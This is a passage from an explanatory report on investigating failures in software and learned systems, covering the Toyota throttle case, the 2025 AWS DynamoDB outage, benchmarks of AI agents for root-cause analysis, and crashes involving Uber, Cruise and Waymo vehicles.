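This explanation fits the complaints well. A driver who presses the wrong pedal will sincerely report that the car surged and the brakes did nothing, and an inspection afterwards will find nothing wrong. The recorder evidence is not fully independent, however, because the recorder gets its accelerator reading through the engine computer and so might not reveal a failure of that computer. NASA had not studied the integrity of recorder data, and the 2005 Camry's recorder stored nothing from before a crash.

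In 2012 a National Academies panel judged that the regulator had been justified in closing its investigation but needed more expertise in electronics.

### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, she could not stop the car. She applied the parking brake, which left long skid marks, but the car ran across the road at the end of the ramp and into an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, and the case went to trial in October 2013.

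Their main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer specialising in software built into machines. He and his colleagues had studied Toyota's code in a guarded room for well over a year, several times as long as NASA had. Barr testified that NASA had not examined the program on the monitor chip, a second processor that reads the sensors and can cut power to the throttle motor. He also disputed what NASA believed about several protections in the main processor.

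| Protection | According to NASA | According to Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Memory hardware | Corrects one flipped bit and detects two | The 2005 Camry had no such hardware |
| Duplicate copies of data | Protect the throttle control variables | Missing for the final throttle command and the operating system's own data |
| Watchdog timer, which restarts a stalled processor | Acts if the lowest-priority task stops running | Does not notice the death of most other tasks |

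The point about the watchdog follows from NASA's own description. The lowest-priority task runs only when nothing more urgent needs the processor. If the processor is overloaded, that task stops and the watchdog restarts the system. But if an important task dies, the processor has more free time, so the lowest-priority task keeps running and the watchdog does not restart the system.

Barr concentrated on a task the court called Task X to protect Toyota's secrets. It calculated the throttle command and also carried out several of the safety checks, so if it stopped, both would stop. The operating system keeps a list of which tasks should run, and changing a single bit in that list could stop Task X. Barr also described how a fault in the software might cause such a change. A program keeps temporary data in an area of memory called the stack. In the Camry, the operating system's data was right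 next to the stack, so a stack overflow would overwrite that data. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41% of the stack. Barr calculated 94%, without counting functions that call themselves, which could push the figure higher.

Experts for the plaintiffs then engineered a test, which NASA had said it could not do. When they flipped the bit that stopped Task X in test Camrys, the throttle no longer followed the pedal. In one run, the task stopped while cruise control was bringing the car back up to its set speed, and the car accelerated past that speed. If the driver pressed the brake after the task stopped, a check on the monitor chip detected the discrepancy and cut the power after a short delay. But if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the check did not act until the driver fully released the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

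Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also testified for the plaintiffs, criticised the design more broadly. Both pedal signals pass through the monitor chip on their way to the main processor, so one fault there could corrupt both. NASA describes the same path and notes that the link between the two chips has no error checks. The argument from near misses concerned separate faults in the pedal's wiring, so it does not apply to a common fault inside the computer. Koopman also pointed to about 10,000 global variables, which any part of the program can change, and to a throttle function that scored 146 on a measure of branching. Engineers often call a function untestable if it scores above 50. Figures like these suggest that a program probably contains undiscovered faults, but they don't identify one.

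Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. It also objected, correctly, that the plaintiffs' experts had created the failure artificially and had never shown it arising in real driving. Barr had found ways in which Task X might die, but he had not seen it die without inducing the failure, and he could not say which fault had occurred in Bookout's car. Any trace in memory would have disappeared when the computer lost power. He thought a software failure was more likely than not. The skid marks don't show who was right, because a driver pressing the wrong pedal would also reach for the parking brake.

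On 24 October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable. It awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family, and decided that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which made punitive damages possible. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum the next day. Two weeks earlier, a jury in Los Angeles had cleared Toyota of liability for a fatal crash in a 2006 Camry. The main issue in that trial was the car's lack of a system to let the brake override the accelerator.

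After the Oklahoma verdict, Toyota began talks to settle hundreds of other injury and death claims. Its two largest payments are weak evidence about the software. A 2012 settlement worth more than $1 billion mainly compensated owners for the lost value of their cars. In 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation and admitted misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals.

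### How far the two reviews disagree

Most of the apparent conflict arises because NASA and NHTSA were trying to explain many complaints, while the jury had to decide whether a defect had probably caused one crash. If software had caused 1% of the 540 strong accelerations reported in Camrys, NHTSA would still be right that drivers and floor mats explain nearly all of them, and about five drivers would still have a valid claim against Toyota.

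Barr's mechanism also fits some complaints better than others. If Task X stops running, the throttle should stay roughly where the last command left it. That could keep a car going on a highway ramp, but it does not by itself explain the many drivers' reports of cars surging from a standstill in parking spaces. Such a surge would also require a corrupted throttle command.

The reviews do contradict each other on whether the 2005 Camry's memory had error-correcting hardware, which anyone with the chip and its documentation could check. NASA also reported that no single corruption it could find would cause unintended acceleration, while the plaintiffs' experts flipped one bit and lost control of the throttle. Barr has the stronger evidence here, since he had seen more of the code and had an experimental result. NASA's second scenario was therefore more than hypothetical, because the system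 could fail in that way once something had changed the bit. NASA's wider conclusion, that the electronics were not a likely cause of the complaints, is still mostly sound because it also rests on the pattern of the complaints and on the inspected cars. LaHood's statement that there was no electronic cause is untenable, and NASA's report never supported it.

Nobody has shown whether Task X died in Bookout's car, because neither the car nor the diagnostic equipment could record what the software was doing just before an unintended acceleration. NASA had pointed out this limitation two years before the trial.

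## Diagnosis from logs and traces, by engineers and by AI

The 2005 Camry kept no record of what its software was doing before a crash. Large online services, by contrast, consist of dozens or hundreds of microservices, nearly all of which record what they do. Separate teams can change individual microservices without knowing much about the others. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RCAEval*, collected data from three demonstration systems, the largest with 64 services, and got at least 8.6 million log lines from each. Such data usually contains evidence of the failure, but a fault in one service makes others slow or unreliable, so much of the alarming data comes from services that have nothing wrong with them.

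### What a running service records

Engineers call these records telemetry and divide them into metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number measured at regular intervals, such as memory use or requests per minute. A log consists of timestamped lines of text that programmers set the program to write. A trace records the path of one request through the system. It has an entry for every call from one service to another, with the call's duration, its outcome and the identifier of the call that led to it, so a tool can assemble the entries into a tree.

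Suppose customers complain that payments take four seconds. The metrics show that the delay began at 14:05. In a trace of one slow payment, the payment service spent 3.9 seconds waiting for the order service, which spent 3.8 of those seconds waiting for its database. Almost all the delay came from the database, and its log contains a warning from 14:04 that the disk is nearly full. As a counterfactual test, an engineer can free some disk space and see whether payments speed up.

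Metrics don't show which request caused which effect, traces show where the time went but not why, and logs mostly contain events a programmer expected. None of them records a call that never took place.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025 a failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a race condition in the software that maintains the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the addresses of machines that can answer. A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which machines to list. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put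 the plans into effect independently of one another, as a precaution against failures. The outage began like this:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but was unusually slow.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The faster Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
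4. The slow Enactor reached the main DynamoDB entry and overwrote it with its old plan. Its check was out of date by then, but it checked only once, at the start.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address in the entry disappeared.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to intervene manually. Like the alarm fault behind the 2003 blackout, the race had been dormant until the timing of two processes triggered it.

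| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | The DynamoDB entry is empty and new connections fail |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS state as the source |
| 02:25 | DNS works again, but new virtual servers still fail to start |
| 05:28 | Virtual servers start again, many without a working network connection |
| 06:52 | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
| 09:36 | Engineers stop the automatic removal of load-balancer capacity |
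| 13:50 | The virtual server service is back to normal |
| 14:20 | The last of the main disruptions ends |

Nearly twelve of the fourteen and a half hours came after engineers had restored DNS. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, needs a current lease on each physical machine before it can start anything new there. Renewing a lease depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out while DynamoDB was down. When it returned, EC2 tried to renew so many leases at once that the renewals timed out before they finished, which added more renewals to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the lease managers.

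EC2 could then start servers, but a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers spread requests over many servers, and the system that checks the load balancers' health brought some of the new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. Its checks then failed even where the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy, so it kept removing working capacity and putting it back.

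An engineer who looked only at telemetry from 07:00 would have seen healthy equipment dropping in and out of service, and a DynamoDB entry that had been correct for four and a half hours. To trace the problem back to the race condition, the engineer would need a timeline of the whole night, because the later stages continued after the failure that triggered them had ended.

A second check just before writing, or a clean-up that could not delete a plan in use, would presumably have prevented the whole event. A limit on the lease queue would not have prevented the DynamoDB failure, but it might have let EC2 recover several hours sooner. As in the CrowdStrike case, the root cause depends on which failure the investigator wants to explain. AWS announced repairs for both: a fix for the race, more protection against wrong DNS plans, tests of lease recovery, and limits on queues and on how much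 capacity a load balancer can remove.

This is the company's own account, and it doesn't explain why the first Enactor was so slow. The mechanism does explain why the automation could not repair the DNS entry afterwards, which a simple mistake in the entry would not explain.

### How a program ranks the suspects

Finding the faulty DNS entry took AWS's engineers 50 minutes. Programs that try to do this automatically usually start by looking for metrics that have changed. A common test compares the current value x with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from before the failure:

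z = (x − μ)/σ

A metric more than three standard deviations from its mean counts as abnormal, but the most abnormal metric may not come from the component that failed. Suppose a database's processor normally runs at 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a fault drives it to 80%, which is 4 standard deviations above the mean. The website that depends on the database normally has an error rate of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the slow database pushes that to 5%, which is 49 standard deviations above the mean. The website looks more abnormal than the database only because its error rate normally varies so little.

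To tell causes from consequences, the program needs a graph with an arrow from each metric to the metrics it affects. It can take the arrows from traces, since a slow service usually slows down its callers, or infer them from the measurements. The best-known way to infer them, the Peter-Clark algorithm, starts by linking every pair of metrics and then removes a link if other metrics account for the correlation between the pair. If the database slows the shopping cart and the cart slows the website, the database and the website will be correlated. But the correlation disappears among moments when the cart was equally slow, so the algorithm removes the direct link between them. The direction of the remaining links is harder to find, because a chain from database to cart to website can produce the same correlations as a chain from website to cart to database.

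Finally, the program ranks the possible causes. Some programs move through the graph at random and pick the metric they visit most often. Another, CIRCA, looks for a metric that changed in a way its own causes in the graph don't explain. If the website's errors still follow the cart's delays as they did before the failure, the website did not cause the failure. The change in the database's load has no such explanation, so CIRCA would rank it first, if the graph's arrows are right.

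Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, tested nine methods of inferring a causal graph and 21 methods of diagnosis. All the common methods of inferring a graph had trouble with large systems and with the direction of arrows. The largest real system in the study had 212 metrics, which make 22,366 pairs. If no two metrics were related, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still link about 1,100 pairs by chance.

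### Scores on deliberately caused failures

RCAEval contains 735 failures caused on purpose, for example by overloading a processor, dropping network packets or planting bugs. The next table shows how often several methods' first guess was the right service in 90 failures of Train Ticket, the system with 64 services.

| Method | Data used | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| TraceRCA | Traces | 66% |
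| CIRCA | Metrics | 32% |
| CausalRCA | Metrics | 22% |
| MicroRank | Traces | 16% |
| RCD | Metrics | 9% |
| CIRCA, extended | Metrics, logs and traces | 6% |

The causal methods did poorly. All 90 faults were in the same five services, so a program that always named one of those five would have scored 20%. TraceRCA, the best method in the table, infers no causal graph. It ranks a service higher when many abnormal requests and few normal ones pass through it, much as other tools rank lines of code by the tests that run them. Giving CIRCA more data made it worse. An extended version of RCD had the right service among its top three in 64% of cases, which would save an engineer time even when its first guess was wrong.

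All these methods have difficulty when the service at fault stops receiving requests and so reports no errors. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop in which the system stopped forwarding requests to the inventory service. The cart's requests to inventory failed, raising the cart's error rate from 1.7% to 32.5%, while inventory itself reported no errors. Two statistical methods that look for rising values ranked inventory's falling request count second to last among 373 metrics. An AI agent that followed failing calls from the website inwards stopped at the cart, the last service still receiving requests. The decisive clue was in the cart's log, where a line recording a refused connection to inventory appeared 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it.

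### AI agents and the evidence for their answers

A language model can read such a line and decide what to look at next. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this in *Cloud-OpsBench*. They injected 754 faults of 57 types into two systems, Online Boutique and Train Ticket, and confirmed that each fault had visible effects. They then saved what twelve diagnostic tools returned while the fault was active. A model receives a description of the symptom, queries the saved responses, and has 20 steps to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. Every model therefore investigates exactly the same incident, which would be impossible on a live system.

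Eleven models averaged 59% on Online Boutique and 49% on Train Ticket. GLM-5.1 had the best score on Online Boutique, 78%, and GPT-5 had the best on Train Ticket, 68%. On Train Ticket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy faults and 89% of the medium ones. It solved none of the hard ones, which were overloads and network delays that left every component looking healthy, and no model solved more than 29% of them.

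Wang and colleagues also listed the facts that an investigator would need to confirm each diagnosis, allowing for different routes to the same answer. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the necessary facts in 33.1% of cases on Online Boutique and 29.4% on Train Ticket. Since it was right in 68% of cases on each system, nearly half of its correct diagnoses lacked the full evidence. In one run, an agent saw a service's response time jump from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and correctly blamed a deliberate delay in the service's code, but it had never opened the code, which contained an explicit three-second pause.

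The list of required facts might have been too strict, so the team checked 100 such runs by hand. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message or event without tracing its source. In 22, it had guessed between explanations that the evidence could not distinguish. In only five had it confirmed the cause in a valid way that the list did not include.

An on-call engineer who can undo a change in a minute can use a good guess about the cause of a failure, because undoing the change tests the guess. An accident investigator or a court often can't run that test. A guess that matches the usual pattern is also least reliable when the failure is unusual.

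Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, looked at how wrong answers arise. They ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open models and sorted the mistakes in the models' reasoning into 16 types. GPT-5 labelled the mistakes in 3,073 runs, and two researchers who checked 30 of these largely agreed with it. Four types went with the largest drop in accuracy:

- fixing on one hypothesis too early
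- repeating steps without progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after evidence had contradicted it

When one of these mistakes was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Difficult cases may cause both the mistakes and the wrong answers, so correcting the mistakes might not remove the whole difference.

The team also withheld one kind of data at a time. Without metrics, the models were worse at locating the fault, and without logs they were worse at identifying its type. Removing traces often improved the results, although TraceRCA, the best method on Train Ticket, used only traces. The models probably did worse with traces because they received them as noisy alerts, which distracted them from rarer signals, whereas TraceRCA analyses traces systematically. These models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their overall accuracy is a poor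 guide to that of current models.

### Simple set-ups and newer models

Many researchers have tried to prevent such mistakes by having agents follow written procedures, work through fixed stages, or vote among several roles. Bi and colleagues compared five of these agents with three simple set-ups: a model called once with a package of evidence, a model that can query the data, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes its own analysis programs. They used 90 cases from eight public collections and counted how often the first answer named a faulty component.

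| Approach | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Codex | 77% |
| Model that queries the data | 73% |
| Single call | 65% |
| Best hand-crafted agent | 53% |
| Best statistical method | 39% |
| CIRCA | 18% |
| RCD | 6% |
| Random choice | 5.5% |

The AI results in the table are averages over two or three mid-tier models. With newer or stronger models, Codex did better, reaching 86% when running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 87% when running either GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. With 90 cases the margin of error is about seven points, so these three are effectively tied. Stronger models were more consistent. Three rounds with the small GPT-6 Luna gave 62%, 69% and 76%, while three with GPT-6.1 Sol all fell between 86% and 88%. The cheapest good combination cost less than a cent per case, and a combination that was right 86% of the time took 45 seconds.

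In the inventory case, one hand-crafted agent matched the incident to a procedure that never reads logs, so it missed the refused connections and named the cart as the cause. Prescribed steps could plausibly explain the wider gap too, but Bi and colleagues did not test whether an agent improves without them.

Preparing the evidence with fixed rules can also work well. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code to reduce the telemetry to short summaries of what was abnormal, and the model reasons only about those. It solved 41% to 44% of the cases in a benchmark called OpenRCA, compared with at most 15% for earlier methods using the same models. Its main competitor there was RCA-Agent, a hand-crafted agent that also lost to the simple set-ups. The single call in Bi's comparison, which beat every hand-crafted agent, also relied on evidence selected by rules. So rules for summarising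 data may do little harm, as long as they don't discard the decisive line.

Agents also seem to miss less evidence when their set-up gives them more freedom. In a Cloud-OpsBench comparison that allowed up to 50 tool calls, GLM-5.1 running in a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls collected the full evidence in 68% of cases on Online Boutique and 38% on Train Ticket. When it ran inside Codex, it did so in 83% and 81%.

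### Trials at two companies

Westermo, a Swedish maker of industrial network equipment, tests its devices every night, and engineers go through the logs when a test fails. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents on two real failures, both using GPT-5.4. Six employees rated the reports and preferred the single agent's for one failure and the team's for the other. Across 120 runs, the single agent took about 40 seconds per report, while the team took about 130 seconds and cost roughly twice as much.

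The engineers valued the log excerpts more than the diagnosis, because the excerpts gave them a place to start even when they rejected the proposed cause. They also worried that a plausible wrong answer would stop people from looking in the right place. The study had no independently confirmed causes, so it shows what the engineers found useful but not how often the agents were right.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of accuracy, using 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks that engineers had already solved. The AI agents received the code as it was just before each repair. A typical incident comes with a recording of several gigabytes and a brief report, which often gives an inaccurate time and sometimes includes the reporter's own theory. Up to five agents analysed each incident separately, and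 only one saw that theory, so that it would not bias the others. Hypotheses ranked higher if several agents reached them independently.

The team of analysts had the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 of the 12 cases, and a single agent using the same model did in 8. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the team and $0.94 for the single agent. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, but one incident shows how separating the analysts can help. A truck had stopped at the edge of a ramp marked as a forbidden drop, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed this theory. An analyst that had not seen the theory found that the excess speed had switched off the search for impassable ground. In another case the reporter's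 theory was useful, and only the analyst that had seen it found the defect.

The agents were better at finding the right file than at explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual repairs judged whether any of the agents' top three hypotheses identified the defect. One accepted a hypothesis in nine cases and the other in four. In three cases the agents named the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted the explanation.

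### From injected faults to real outages

In these benchmarks, "root cause" usually means the component where somebody put the fault, so a score of 87% on injected faults does not mean that an agent would explain 87% of real outages. For the Amazon outage, the correct answer would be DynamoDB's DNS system, which engineers identified after 50 minutes. The score would not measure whether the agent could explain the race between the Enactors or why EC2 stayed down for hours after the DNS repair.

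Benchmark cases are also tidier than real ones. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and kept 348, removing those with several faults, no visible evidence, or trouble that had started beforehand. Wang and colleagues dropped 46 of 800 planned faults for Cloud-OpsBench because they didn't produce stable or diagnosable symptoms. This screening makes the comparisons fairer, but it removes the elusive and overlapping faults that investigators find hardest.

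Results don't carry over reliably from one benchmark to another. According to *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), studies typically test a method on one or two systems with two or three types of fault. Pham, Ha and Zhang found that success on computer-generated data may not predict success on running systems. In Riddell's study, the best model included the right component and fault type in its top three answers in up to 36% of cases on one system but only 9% on another.

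The rankings are probably more trustworthy than the percentages. A method that can't find a single injected fault in a small shop is unlikely to diagnose a failure like Amazon's, and the simple set-ups beat the hand-crafted agents on every model that ran both. The Volvo design is better for estimating success on real failures, because it uses real incidents, hides the later repair and has engineers judge the explanation. But it needs many more cases, since finding the right file in 10 of 12 incidents is compatible with a true success rate from about 52% to 98%.

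## What changes when behaviour is learned and not written

The successful investigations described so far usually ended at something a person had written, such as the list of 20 values in CrowdStrike's sensor or the single check in Amazon's DNS software. Driverless cars and AI assistants also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody wrote that behaviour, so an investigator can't look for the place where someone wrote it wrongly.

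### How training sets behaviour

Most learned components are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that combines its input with stored numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains this with the phrase "to be or not to". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program compares these with the actual next word, "be". It usually scores the prediction like this:

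loss = −ln(probability given to the correct word)

If the model gives "be" a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61, and at 90% it is 0.11. The program calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this for an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. They choose the data and the scoring, but do not set any of the weights by hand.

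Suppose the engineers of the furnace controller replaced the line "if temp < 900" with a small network trained on records of a skilled operator switching the heater on and off. The network might also switch the heater off at around 900 degrees, but no single weight would contain the number 900. If the sensors never failed while the operator was at work, the training data would contain no example of what to do when they fail. The network would still switch the heater on or off during a sensor failure, but the engineers would have to run it to find out which.

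### The earlier methods, one at a time

An analyst can extend a fault tree into written code because each type of statement has its own fault-tree template. A neural network mostly repeats one type of step, a weighted sum followed by a simple function, and a large share of the weights contributes to every output. Those contributions aren't events that either happened or didn't, so the tree has to stop at a leaf such as "network misses the pedestrian".

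Developers can measure how often a network misses pedestrians in test images. Multiplying that rate to estimate the chance of repeated misses is dangerous because it assumes that each miss is independent. If the network misses pedestrians in 1% of images, ten independent misses in a row would be practically impossible. But a network that misses a woman pushing a bicycle in one image will probably miss her in the next nine too.

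Code review helps little, because the code that runs a network can be short and is the same for a good network and a bad one. Program slicing doesn't help either, because nearly the whole network can affect each output. Proofs are possible for small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 weights each. The networks took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so the team could define exactly which outputs would be wrong. Doing the same for a network that detects pedestrians would require a condition on pixels that distinguishes pictures with a pedestrian from pictures without one, and nobody knows how to write that condition.

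The lack of a specification also makes testing harder. People can label pictures by hand, but two careful readers may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer to an open question is wrong. Investigators may therefore have to decide whether there was a failure before they can look for its cause.

Engineers can still use fault injection to find out how well a network tolerates faulty memory or sabotage. It doesn't locate a mistake the network learned, because such a mistake leaves no damaged weight to find. The effect of an injected fault depends heavily on which bit is flipped. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32 bits, flipping one of them changes it by 0.00000006, while flipping another turns it into a number with 39 digits. Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues (2019) chose 13 bits out of 93 million in an image classifier and flipped them. Its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better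 than guessing among its 1,000 categories, whereas flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Language models add a further difficulty, since they normally choose each word at random according to the calculated probabilities. One run with a suspected cause and one without it therefore prove very little, and investigators have to compare rates. Suppose a bad answer appears in 1% of runs before an update and 3% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs about 760 runs of each version. (Resampling, which restarts a model many times from one point in a recorded run, applies the same idea to longer tasks.)

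Methods that don't require looking inside the network carry over best to learned behaviour. Investigators can replay a recorded input, and the network will repeat its output exactly if they also fix the random choices and the order of the arithmetic. They can also bisect versions to find the release that introduced a behaviour. But if that release contains a newly trained network, they can't continue the search by halving a list of edits, because all the weights changed at once. Most systems with a learned component still contain a great deal of written code, which engineers can read and test as before.

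### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's records, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels the software gave her and where it predicted she would go.

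| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

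The labels were wrong, but the NTSB could trace much of what followed to design decisions. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. By then it could not prevent the collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe.

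The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, stopping from 44.6 mph within those limits takes about 42 metres, so the car had to begin braking about 2.1 seconds before it would have reached her. The sensors had been detecting her for 3.5 seconds by then. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it might well have predicted her path in time, even under the wrong label.

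Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed perfect sensors.

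It is less clear why the system kept changing its label for the woman. Classifiers of this kind are normally learned. The NTSB says the system failed to label her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This explains the missing path prediction better than it explains why the system labelled her a vehicle and then a bicycle. The investigators could make useful recommendations without explaining the changing labels. They concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and they criticised Uber's safety culture.

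### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the dragging to the subsystem that controls what the car does after a collision. The car either stays where it is or pulls out of traffic, depending on factors such as the point of impact and its apparent severity. The subsystem registered a side impact and made the car pull over. Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations for similar situations. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company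 then updated the subsystem and reported that the new version would have kept the car stationary.

Exponent, the engineering firm that had worked for Toyota in the throttle dispute, also analysed the crash for Cruise. Philip Koopman, who had testified against Toyota, examined its findings. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. That can be true only in the narrow sense that every part worked as built, because the same findings contain a series of mistakes:

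- The car sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be gone in time.
- Its predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users.
- It lost continuous track of her two seconds before hitting her. Braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would still have avoided contact.
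- A mapping error contributed to the decision to pull over.

Engineers could write the missing function in the second item and correct the data error in the fourth, but the first and third are harder to trace. Koopman notes that the car's own body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors just before impact, which helps to explain the false side impact but not why the tracking had already become intermittent while she was several metres away.

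NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but the recall addressed only how the cars behaved after a collision. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved collisions. The agency closed the case because of the recall and because Cruise had gone out of business. It made no finding on the cars' caution around pedestrians, which depended partly on learned predictions.

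### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 and 2026

Waymo's investigation of its driverless cars shows how much an investigator can learn from version history. In autumn 2025, some of the cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to a release dated 20 August. An older feature was designed to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and with the new predictions it sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus.

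As in the CrowdStrike case, a new release had activated something that had been harmless before. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was learned, but it could fix the problem either way. Its update, installed on all 3,067 affected vehicles in November, stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The failure looked the same but had a different immediate cause, so it doesn't show that the November repair failed. Replaying the September scenes with the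 new software would test the repair more directly.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

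A company can also limit harm before it has a fix. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could drive its cars into standing water on faster roads. While working on a fix, the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice.

### Is it the model or the software around it?

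An AI assistant's answers depend on the model, the servers, the method of choosing each word, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator adds to every conversation. When the answers get worse, users tend to assume that the company has changed the model, even though the cause may lie elsewhere. CSET gives examples of failures caused by the system prompt and by training. In 2025 the chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa because someone had tampered with its system prompt. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT models began mentioning goblins oddly often because of their training.

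Investigators can tell whether a fault is in the weights or in the software that serves the model by swapping one at a time. They save the complete input, including the system prompt, and run it many times with the same weights on a trusted installation. If the bad answers disappear, the fault is probably in the serving software. If they persist, investigators keep the software and try older weights.

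Anthropic faced this problem in August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the software that serves the model.

| Bug | Known extent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 5 August, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Worse answers |
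| A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | Some requests to three models, from 25 August to 2 September at the latest | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious mistakes in code |
| A fault in the compiler for those chips | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for two other models | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out |

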